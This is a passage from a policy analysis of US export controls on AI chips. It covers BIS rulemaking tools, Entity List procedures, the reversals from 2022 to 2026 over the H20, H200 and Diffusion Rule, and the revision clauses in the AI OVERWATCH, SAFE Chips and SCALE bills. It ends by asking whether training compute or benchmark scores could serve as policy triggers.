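| Letter to a company | At once | Indefinitely | The restriction stays |
| Interim final rule | Around the day of publication | Indefinitely | The rule stays |
| 0Y521 classification | On publication | One year, with extensions | The restriction ends |
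| Temporary general license | On publication | A set period | The permission ends |
| Entity List entry | After a committee vote | Indefinitely | The restriction stays |
| Suspension | On a date BIS chooses | A set period | The restriction returns |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a certain product or buyer. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) describes this power to inform exporters individually instead of amending the regulations. Nvidia learned by letter in August 2022 that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, six weeks before the first public rule. Other companies and the public may learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it.

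Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this requirement, so BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is opened to comments afterward. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which covers companies at least half owned by listed firms, took effect the day before its official publication.

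The **0Y521 series** is the only one of the six tools that ends a restriction by default. It lets BIS control a new technology quickly while officials decide on a permanent classification. An item leaves the series after one year unless BIS acts. BIS can extend the control twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed that other countries adopt it too. To extend it further, the head of BIS must find that doing so serves national security or foreign policy.

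In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images, and required a license for every destination except Canada. It extended the control in January 2021 and January 2022. When BIS began to control AI chips in October 2022, it gave them a permanent classification instead, so the chip controls stay in force without renewal.

Temporary general licenses let companies continue certain trade for a limited time after a new restriction. When BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued one that allowed some existing business to continue for 90 days. BIS extended the license several times before letting it expire in August 2020.

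### Who can add and remove names

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs a majority vote to add an entity and a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. This rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

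Suppose that four agencies vote and that each independently has an 80% chance of supporting any proposal. A proposal to add a name, which needs three votes, would pass about 82% of the time, while a proposal to remove one, which needs all four, would pass about 41% of the time.

A single agency's objection can be overturned, because any agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president. The unanimity rule therefore makes removing a name slower and harder, but a determined president can still have one removed.

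The government also keeps a list of approved foreign buyers, called validated end users, who can receive certain goods without individual licenses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the voting rule is reversed, so approving a buyer takes a unanimous vote and removing one takes a majority. Both rules make it easier to restrict trade than to allow it.

The written rules may not describe how the agencies decide in practice. *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, in The Business Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to put the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. If all four sat on the committee that votes on additions, they had enough votes. But the committee's 30-day deadline for a vote starts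 only when its chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal, so the chair can block an addition by not circulating it, even if it has enough votes to pass.

Additions to the Entity List have greatly outnumbered removals in the years for which figures are available. MUFG's *Higher Friction Geopolitics* (2023) reports that the list grew to nearly 2,500 entities and sub-entities between 1997 and July 2023. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that BIS added more than 340 parties in 2024 alone. MLex's *Dozens of entities added to US Commerce Department export controls list* (2024) reports that in one action that October, BIS added 26 entities and removed two, one that had dissolved and one that had reformed. BIS has also used removal as a diplomatic reward. When it removed three Indian entities, its head at the time described the removals as an incentive to work with the United States.

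These figures are weaker evidence of a ratchet than they look, because smuggling networks keep moving to new companies and the Entity List has to grow just to keep up. BIS had added nobody since October 2025, and CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter. Officials can thus weaken this control by not adding to the list, even though every existing entry stays in force.

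The committee must review the list regularly, and BIS says it does so every year. It must consider whether the original grounds for each listing still apply, but the regulation does not require it to publish its findings. A listed company can ask to be removed, but the reply only has to state the decision, and the company cannot appeal it through BIS's usual process. Moloney (2025) argues that the committee should give listed companies factual reasons and a more realistic timetable for removal.

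### Thirteen changes in four years

The table below lists the main changes to AI chip controls and to the rules on which buyers they cover. The last column gives officials' public reasons, which may differ from what they discussed in private.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main public reason | Evidence about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | Tighter | China's military use of AI | General claims |
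| October 2023 | Wider chip limits | Tighter | Closing loopholes | General claims |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and chipmaking tools; 140 companies listed | Tighter | Slowing China's chip production | Mostly about chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter for most countries | Keeping the most advanced AI in trusted hands | A forecast set the limits |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | None |
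| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Looser | Burdens on companies and allies | None |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Keeping China on US chips | None |
| September 2025 | Ownership rule | Tighter | Evasion through subsidiaries | None |
| November 2025 | Ownership rule suspended | Looser | Trade agreement with China | None |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | US leadership in AI | None |
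| July 2026 | License-free chips for approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Looser | A 2025 cooperation agreement | None |
| November 9, 2026 | Suspension extended by two months | Looser | None stated | None |
| November 16, 2026 | Limits on Southeast Asia, Brazil and remote access | Tighter | Evasion through foreign data centers | Use of rented chips |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept revising its chip controls because Nvidia designed new chips to fall outside them. The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the new versions in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

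BIS was expected to update the controls at least once a year, according to press reports cited in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). No law required these updates, and each one through 2024 made the controls stricter. In the 1990s, the government had loosened its limits on computer exports because ordinary products kept exceeding them.

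### The Diffusion Rule's long withdrawal

The Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before leaving office. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*, eighteen close allies were mostly exempt, while license applications for embargoed countries such as China would probably be refused.

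The remaining countries faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import. An approved company based in one of these countries could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years to build data centers in a given country. A country without such a company could import only 50,000. The larger limit was meant to let a buyer train an AI model about twelve months, or one generation, behind the best in the world.

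This limit is the clearest case of an AI forecast built into a chip control. To set it, officials had to predict how large the leading computing clusters would be two years later. If the clusters grew faster than predicted, buyers would fall more than a year behind, and if they grew more slowly, 320,000 chips might be enough to catch up. The rule's separate limit for AI models was meant to adjust as freely available models improved, but the chip quantities were fixed.

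The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Public comments were due the same day. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would burden US companies and offend countries outside the top group.

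After the announcement, the rule stayed in the regulations, unused, for 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports.

That left exporters unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

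A related rule from January 2025 required chip foundries to check who their customers really were. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, complained that foundries could not tell whether they still had to make these checks before exporting some unfinished chips (Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). A government can abandon a rule quickly by announcement, but companies still need to know which rules apply in its place.

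### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip in China. Five days later, it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July, the administration said it would allow the sales.

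In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Eight months earlier, the government had blocked sales of the H20, which is about six times less powerful according to an estimate that Tang and Tran cite.

The administration's argument concerned the market for chips. Khawam explains that the White House adviser David Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for US restrictions to help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei grow. This is a serious argument that market data could test, but it does not depend on how soon very capable AI arrives. The administration had not published any finding that AI was advancing more slowly or that Chinese AI had become less dangerous.

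Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the January 2026 rule as essentially putting the president's social media posts into law. The rule's limits also seem to be based on particular products. Its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, one of BIS's two example chips. The accompanying 25% tariff covers chips in two narrow bands, one around the H200 and the other from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP.

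The January rule kept the license requirement, so BIS can still refuse any sale. It also kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China through another country.

The change affected trade much less than its terms allowed. Khawam calculates that the rule's cap on shipments would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of the H200's class, but Nvidia said in August that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centers was near zero. Resistance from the Chinese government appears to be much of the reason. Chinese customs stopped clearing H200 chips in January, and officials reportedly told companies to avoid buying them unless necessary. A review based only on what the rule permits would greatly overestimate how many chips China had received.

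### The suspended ownership rule

BIS's ownership rule was in force for 42 days. Bessent announced its suspension in a television interview on October 30, 2025, and a one-sentence White House notice followed on November 1, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025). BIS published the legal text of the suspension afterward.

The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China agreed to suspend its own export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to US users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025).

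The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) said the bureau would use the year to evaluate the security interests at stake. That evaluation could have served as a review with a deadline, since the expanded controls would return on November 10, 2026 unless the bureau acted.

In late September 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until January 10, 2027. BIS did not confirm until November that the suspension would also continue, and companies had to assume in the meantime that it would, as the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains. The official notice appeared on November 9, the last day of the original suspension.

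BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS said, as it had a year earlier, that it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would do so in a later rulemaking. The new date matches the truce and does not suggest that the promised evaluation needed two more months.

### The limits on Southeast Asia

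Data centers in Southeast Asia had rented computing power to Chinese customers since 2022, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict this until November 16, 2026. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

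That was good evidence of a weakness in the controls, but it had built up gradually and does not explain why BIS acted when it did. BIS acted after weeks of press reports about Megaspeed, which had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days earlier over reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. President Trump was also on his way to Asia, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping.

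The rule carried BIS's name, but the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

The rule was due to take effect three days after its announcement, with 60 days for comments. Data centers that already served Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a license (CNA, *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*). US companies operating in the five countries were exempt from the new license requirement on shipments if they met reporting rules.

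### Whether the controls can only tighten

All four of the listed changes under President Biden tightened the controls, but six of the nine under President Trump loosened them, which contradicts a strong version of the ratchet claim. Loosening was also fast, with the suspension of the ownership rule taking effect eleven days after Bessent announced it.

Of the six steps that loosened the controls, only two removed a license requirement, or exempted buyers from one, with no end date. These were the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, and the July 2026 change for the United Arab Emirates, described in the Federal Register. The other four eased a restriction without repealing it. BIS can stop H20 or H200 sales by refusing licenses, and the ownership rule will return unless BIS acts.

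Officials could defend this difference because they cannot recover chips that have already shipped. But it gives sellers and their customers less certainty than it gives the companies that benefit from the restrictions.

The record covers only four years and two presidents, and the change in direction coincided with a change of president. It shows that a new administration can reverse its predecessor's policy, but it is less useful for judging whether an administration will loosen its own controls when the evidence changes. The best example of an administration loosening its own control is the H20, and it did so for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

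### What discretion gains and costs

The argument for leaving these decisions to officials is that they can act faster than Congress. BIS can stop a shipment within days by sending a letter, while Congress took about 15 years to undo its rule on satellites. If AI suddenly became more dangerous, BIS could restrict chips long before Congress passed a bill.

However, officials may be slow to decide even when they can change the rules quickly. They could have acted on remote access at any time after 2022, though some doubted that existing law covered it. When they finally prepared a rule, Chinese companies heard about it and tried to secure foreign computing capacity before it arrived. A short gap between announcing a rule and putting it into effect helps little if press reports have already given companies weeks of warning.

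Discretion also lets a president trade security rules for other things. Khawam notes that the United States had long treated such controls as outside trade negotiations. Exchanging the ownership rule for access to rare earths may have been a good bargain, since a shortage could have hurt US manufacturers badly. But it showed China that restricting materials could win relief from US controls. A control that was once part of a deal is also hard to present later as purely a security measure. When the November 2026 limits appeared, China's foreign ministry called them economic coercion and a departure from what the two countries had agreed.

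Uncertainty about the rules hurts companies even when no rule is in force. Before the November rule came out, lenders put some Malaysian data-center deals on hold because nobody could say when the chips would arrive, according to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. The yearly votes on China's tariffs had a similar effect, though their dates were known in advance.

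Errors are harder to find when there is no duty to explain. BIS never had to say whether the ownership rule had caught anyone in the 42 days it was in force, or what the agency learned during the year it had set aside for an evaluation. A legal duty to publish that evaluation would have added little work and would not have delayed the suspension. Legislators would also need to decide which agencies the duty binds. A review clause for chip controls would normally name only the Commerce Department, but the Treasury announced the suspension and helped write the November 2026 rule.

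## Revision clauses in the AI chip bills of 2025 and 2026

Some members of Congress want to write chip export limits into law to give officials less discretion over them. Senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, the same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. House members introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act two weeks later, and John Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act in April 2026. None of the three bills has a sunset clause. The first two would keep chip limits in place for a fixed minimum period, while the SCALE Act would recalculate its limit every year.

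Only the AI OVERWATCH Act is close to becoming law. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. They had not yet released the final text. The SAFE Chips Act was still in committee in May, according to LegiList's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors for Moolenaar's bill and no action after its introduction.

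The table uses the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act from April 2026.

| Provision | Who must act | By when | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH: freeze on licenses | The Commerce Secretary, by sending Congress a strategy | No deadline | The strategy must cover listed topics but need not reach any particular finding | The freeze continues |
| AI OVERWATCH: chip limits | BIS, with a majority vote of an interagency committee | No earlier than 24 months after the strategy | No harm to national security, and an updated strategy | The limits stay |
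| SAFE Chips: chip limits | The Commerce Secretary, with a majority vote of an interagency committee | No earlier than 30 months after enactment | A briefing on the effects of the change | The limits and the ban stay |
| SCALE: export limit | The Commerce Secretary | Within a year of enactment, then yearly | Performance and output of Chinese chips | Not stated; the old limit would probably stay |
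| SCALE: measures behind the limit | The Commerce Secretary, unless a committee of Congress objects | No earlier than 24 months after the first assessment | A written justification | The measures stay |

### The freeze and the lock in the AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-center chips into two groups. "Restricted" chips include those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models. BIS would have to refuse every license to sell restricted chips to China and other "countries of concern". It could still license less powerful "covered" chips, such as the H200, after notifying Congress.

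Before that, however, the law would cancel existing licenses for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". An agency that misses a review deadline usually loses nothing, but here a department that wanted to license sales would have to deliver the strategy first. If it opposed sales, it could prolong the freeze by never finishing the strategy.

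The strategy must assess whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips, which is one of the main factual disputes about the controls. It must also estimate, as far as possible, what AI capabilities China would have if it relied on its own chips. But the freeze would end and the ban on restricted chips would continue regardless of the findings. The U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) assigned these assessments to the Director of National Intelligence. The Senate version assigns them to the Commerce Secretary, whose department issues the licenses, and requires the secretary to coordinate with the director.

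BIS could not change the bill's technical limits until 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, and would then need a majority vote of the interagency committee. At least 30 days before a change, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy. The change would also have to pose "no adverse impact" on national security. Read literally, this condition would rule out loosening the limits for almost any chip with a military use.

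The lock mainly restricts loosening the controls. BIS could still tighten them under its ordinary powers, and any data-center chip it added to its own AI chip categories would generally count as covered.

The bill is also stricter about new chips than old ones. A data-center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 is restricted if its TPP is 4,800 or more, while the older H200, at about 16,000, is covered but not restricted. Khawam explains that this rule would stop companies from designing chips just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. The rule also means that a new chip with less than a third of the H200's computing power would still face a ban when the lock ended, however ordinary it had become.

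### From 24 months to a reported 18

The original House bill locked its limits for 18 months, after which changing them required only a majority committee vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee extended the lock to 24 months and added a separate ban on the strongest chips before approving the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The sponsor, Brian Mast, kept both changes in the amendment he offered to the House defense bill in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate defense bill in July.

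According to Eastland, the version for the final defense bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Her sources said the text had changed little during the final negotiations. She does not say whether the 18 months would start at enactment or when the strategy is delivered.

The length of the lock would affect which president could change the limits. If the law took effect at the end of December 2026 and the Commerce Department delivered its strategy immediately, a 24-month lock would end about three weeks before the next president takes office in January 2029. An 18-month lock would end in mid-2028, leaving the Trump administration more than six months to loosen the limits. If the strategy took six months to write and the lock ran from its delivery, an 18-month lock would end in late December 2028 and a 24-month lock in mid-2029.

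### Minimum periods and sunsets

Under the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), the duty to refuse licenses has no end date. After 30 months, the Commerce Secretary may change which chips the ban covers, but nobody has to reconsider the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) described the act as halting licenses for at least 30 months, which can sound like an expiry date.

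A minimum period and a sunset have different effects when a forecast changes. Suppose evidence a year after enactment shows that very capable AI is much further away than lawmakers believed. Under a 24-month minimum period, officials must wait another year before they can loosen the limits, but they are not required to loosen them then. Under a 24-month sunset, the limits expire after that year unless Congress renews them. Congress could amend the law sooner in either case.

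The lock is more useful if the forecast was right but a president wants to trade the control for something else, as happened with the ownership rule and rare earths. A sunset doesn't prevent such a trade before it takes effect. A law could combine the two, for example by forbidding officials to loosen a limit for 18 months and ending the limit after four years unless Congress votes to keep it.

A lock does no harm if no useful evidence arrives before it ends. In the earlier worked example, officials received a signal about AI timelines after three years, so a two-year lock would not have delayed their response. If the signal had come after one year, the lock would have delayed the response by a year and caused a loss of 1.12, a small part of the control's value. The loss could be much larger if officials had no duty to act afterward.

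### The SCALE Act's moving limit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026) comes closest of the three to a rolling threshold. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best AI chip that China makes in large numbers. A Chinese chip counts only if its makers can produce enough to meet at least 25% of annual demand from buyers in China and the other countries of concern. If no Chinese chip qualifies, the department would have to refuse every application.

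In this invented example of how the limit could move, chip A has a TPP of 10,000, chip B 16,000 and chip C 24,000. The percentages are the share of demand that each chip could meet.

| Year | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Best chip that qualifies | Highest export limit allowed (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | None | No exports |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 0% | A | 11,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 0% | A | 11,000 |
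| 4 | 15% | 30% | 5% | B | 17,600 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 20% | None | Disputed |

The limit stays at 11,000 while production of chip B grows, then jumps by 60% when B passes the 25% mark. The H200 becomes eligible only in year 4. The bill also requires measures of memory and of the speed of connections between chips, which could still rule out the H200.

In year 5 the three Chinese chips can together meet half of demand, but none reaches 25% alone. The bill requires the department to refuse all applications in that case. It also forbids the Secretary from lowering the limit from the previous year's level without a written finding that a specific security threat requires it. The bill does not specify how these two rules interact.

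The 110% figure is a maximum, so the Secretary could choose a lower limit and leave it there. The bill also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to loosen controls or approve licenses. Chinese progress therefore allows the Secretary to raise the limit but does not require it. However, the rule against lowering the limit would make any increase hard to reverse.

A separate cap could make the formula almost irrelevant. The department must presume denial of any sale that would bring the total AI hardware available to countries of concern above 5% of the total in the United States. The cap counts chips made in China and chips rented abroad as well as imports, so growth in Chinese production, which raises the formula's export limit, also leaves less room for exports under the cap.

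Recent shipment figures suggest the cap could be tight. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt's article against the chip bills, states that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. For those chips alone to stay within 5%, the United States would need hardware equivalent to at least 11.4 million of them. The cap also conflicts with one of the bill's stated aims, crowding Chinese chipmakers out of their home market with American hardware.

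The yearly schedule also has a gap. Officials must reset the limit every year from an assessment of Chinese chips, but a new assessment is due only after an "update" to the measures. If "update" means a change to the measures themselves, officials could not change them for two years after the first assessment, so two yearly limits might rest on the same data.

After those two years, a single committee in either house could block the removal or modification of a measure by objecting in writing. A court might strike down that rule, since the Supreme Court rejected a one-house veto in *Chadha*. The introduced bill matches the discussion draft of the *SCALE Act* (2026) on all these points, including two mistaken cross-references.

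### AI progress as evidence

None of the three bills contains a trigger tied to AI capabilities or refers to a date by which very capable AI might arrive. The SAFE Chips Act would require the Commerce Secretary to brief Congress before changing the limits on how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities. The change would not depend on the briefing's findings.

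The AI OVERWATCH Act calls for a plan to "win the artificial intelligence race" but does not define winning. Mast's amendment would add a yearly Defense Department report on the Chinese army's use of AI but would not tie the chip limits to the report's findings. The SCALE Act uses harder evidence, but only about how soon China can make enough advanced chips for itself. The near-term case for controls also depends on when the AI that matters will arrive, which the act does not cover.

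The bills' progress in November 2026 also had little to do with new evidence about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the push for stricter controls to the scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent. Concern about chip smuggling is a good reason to track chips and audit buyers, but a weaker reason to set a lock at 18 or 24 months.

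### The arms-sales record

The AI OVERWATCH Act's notice requirement copies the system for foreign arms sales. BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and proposed license for covered chips at least 30 days before approving a sale, or 60 days if it sent them during the summer. It would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that the sale would not harm national security or the US lead in total computing power. BIS could not avoid the process by issuing a general license.

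The House bill of December 2025 also provided for a joint resolution to block a sale, with fast procedures for considering it. Mast's June version kept the resolution but dropped the fast procedures, and the Senate version has neither. Without such a clause, Congress could still pass a law against a sale, but the law's opponents could more easily delay the vote.

According to Khawam, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since 1976, and none has blocked a sale. The president can veto such a resolution. Even with the large majorities they won in November 2026, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.

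Congress has more influence than those 300 failed resolutions suggest, because members often settle their objections before the formal notice. The State Department usually gives committees 20 to 40 days of confidential notice first. If a committee leader objects, the department generally delays the formal notice until it and the leader have negotiated a solution. The count of failed resolutions therefore omits sales that officials changed or dropped at this stage.

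Chip licenses have no such informal process, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's aims. Even the arms-sales process depends on cooperation. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection. The notice requirement would still give Congress a record it now lacks of who is buying which chips and why BIS thinks each sale is safe. Congress could use that record when it next considered the limits, even if it never stopped a sale.

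### Fixed rules or discretion

The sponsors' best argument is that officials cannot retrieve chips after a sale, so Congress should prevent hasty changes in policy. They also present their bills as making existing policy permanent. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) described the bill as writing the administration's current limits into law, but Trump loosened those limits the same month. The Office of Senator Jim Banks likewise described the AI OVERWATCH Act as writing the January 2026 rule into law. That is true of the 21,000 TPP line but misleading about the freeze, the cancellation of licenses and the treatment of new chips, none of which were in the January rule.

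Moolenaar argues for a formula instead, saying that "objective metrics" would be fairer to American business (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). A published formula would also let companies predict changes, as long as they could predict how the Secretary would use the discretion allowed below 110%.

The White House argues that a president who wants to keep China dependent on American chips needs discretion to adjust sales as China responds. When a social media post called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks replied, "Correct." The constitutional objection to the bill is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. The practical objection is stronger, because a president bound by a statute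 cannot quickly offer China relief or withdraw it.

By November 2026 the administration was helping to shape the bill without endorsing it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers. Trump has also repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. He and the sponsors currently disagree less about whether to sell China those chips than about who should have the authority to change that policy.

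Companies fear that the bills would make them lose customers permanently. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, argues that the chip bills could undermine US competitiveness and complicate export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. Townhall says that customers who invest in a competing system are hard to win back, and that Huawei's shipments were just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and had since risen.

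Huawei's growth is weak evidence about the effect of a new ban because it came while US rules allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 and Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a law against Blackwell sales would cost it little at first. But it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and the AI OVERWATCH Act's memory limits may cover some of those chips.

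Khawam would replace the outright ban with notice and review for every advanced chip. He argues that a ban reflects Congress's view of the threat in one year and can survive through inertia after that view changes, as the satellite rule did. His alternative would let officials respond to new evidence without waiting for a lock to end. But to stop a determined president, Congress would have to rely on the kind of resolution that has never blocked an arms sale.

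## Whether AI progress can be measured well enough to trigger policy

None of the three chip bills ties its limits to what AI systems can do. A law that did would need a measure officials could trust. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), the length of the tasks a model can complete, and expert forecasts. Each would have caused problems for a law that relied on it in 2026.

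### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can verify it afterward. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. But compute is an imprecise guide to how dangerous a model is, so the paper recommends using it only to select models for closer examination. It also recommends that every threshold include a way to update it.

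Three rules handle updating differently.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who must act to change it | By when | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | No deadline | Technical change, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware | The threshold stays |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The state legislature | No deadline; recommendations due by January 1, 2027, then yearly | A state agency's review of recent developments | The threshold stays |
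| Diffusion Rule (abandoned) | 10²⁶, or higher as open models improved | Nobody | Whenever a stronger open model appeared | The most powerful open model | The threshold still rises |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold carries systemic risk, and the developer must then test the model for such risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses its threshold to decide which developers must report on the safety of their models. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

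The Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download those of an open model. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreign buyers could already download the better model. Officials would therefore not have had to update the threshold as open models improved. But the threshold depended on what developers around the world chose to release, so the release of a dangerous open model would have loosened the rule.

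A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Kolt and colleagues report that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, leading developers go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, and a threshold of 10²⁵ soon covers many models well behind the best. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

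Officials who track only compute can also miss a change in the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

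### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but the best models now quickly reach scores near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its leading model, claims scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games without instructions, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws. These tests can hardly measure further progress. A law that relied on them would need new tests, and whoever chose them would in effect be changing the policy.

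The result can also depend on the test setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, scored Astra at 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says the first setup let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the second discarded that reasoning so that models from different companies could compete on equal terms. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers had no access to the first setup.

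A trigger set at 80% would have fired under only one of the two setups. The standard setup is better for ranking companies, but a safety trigger should probably use the one that allows more memory, since people who misuse a model will give it as much memory as it needs.

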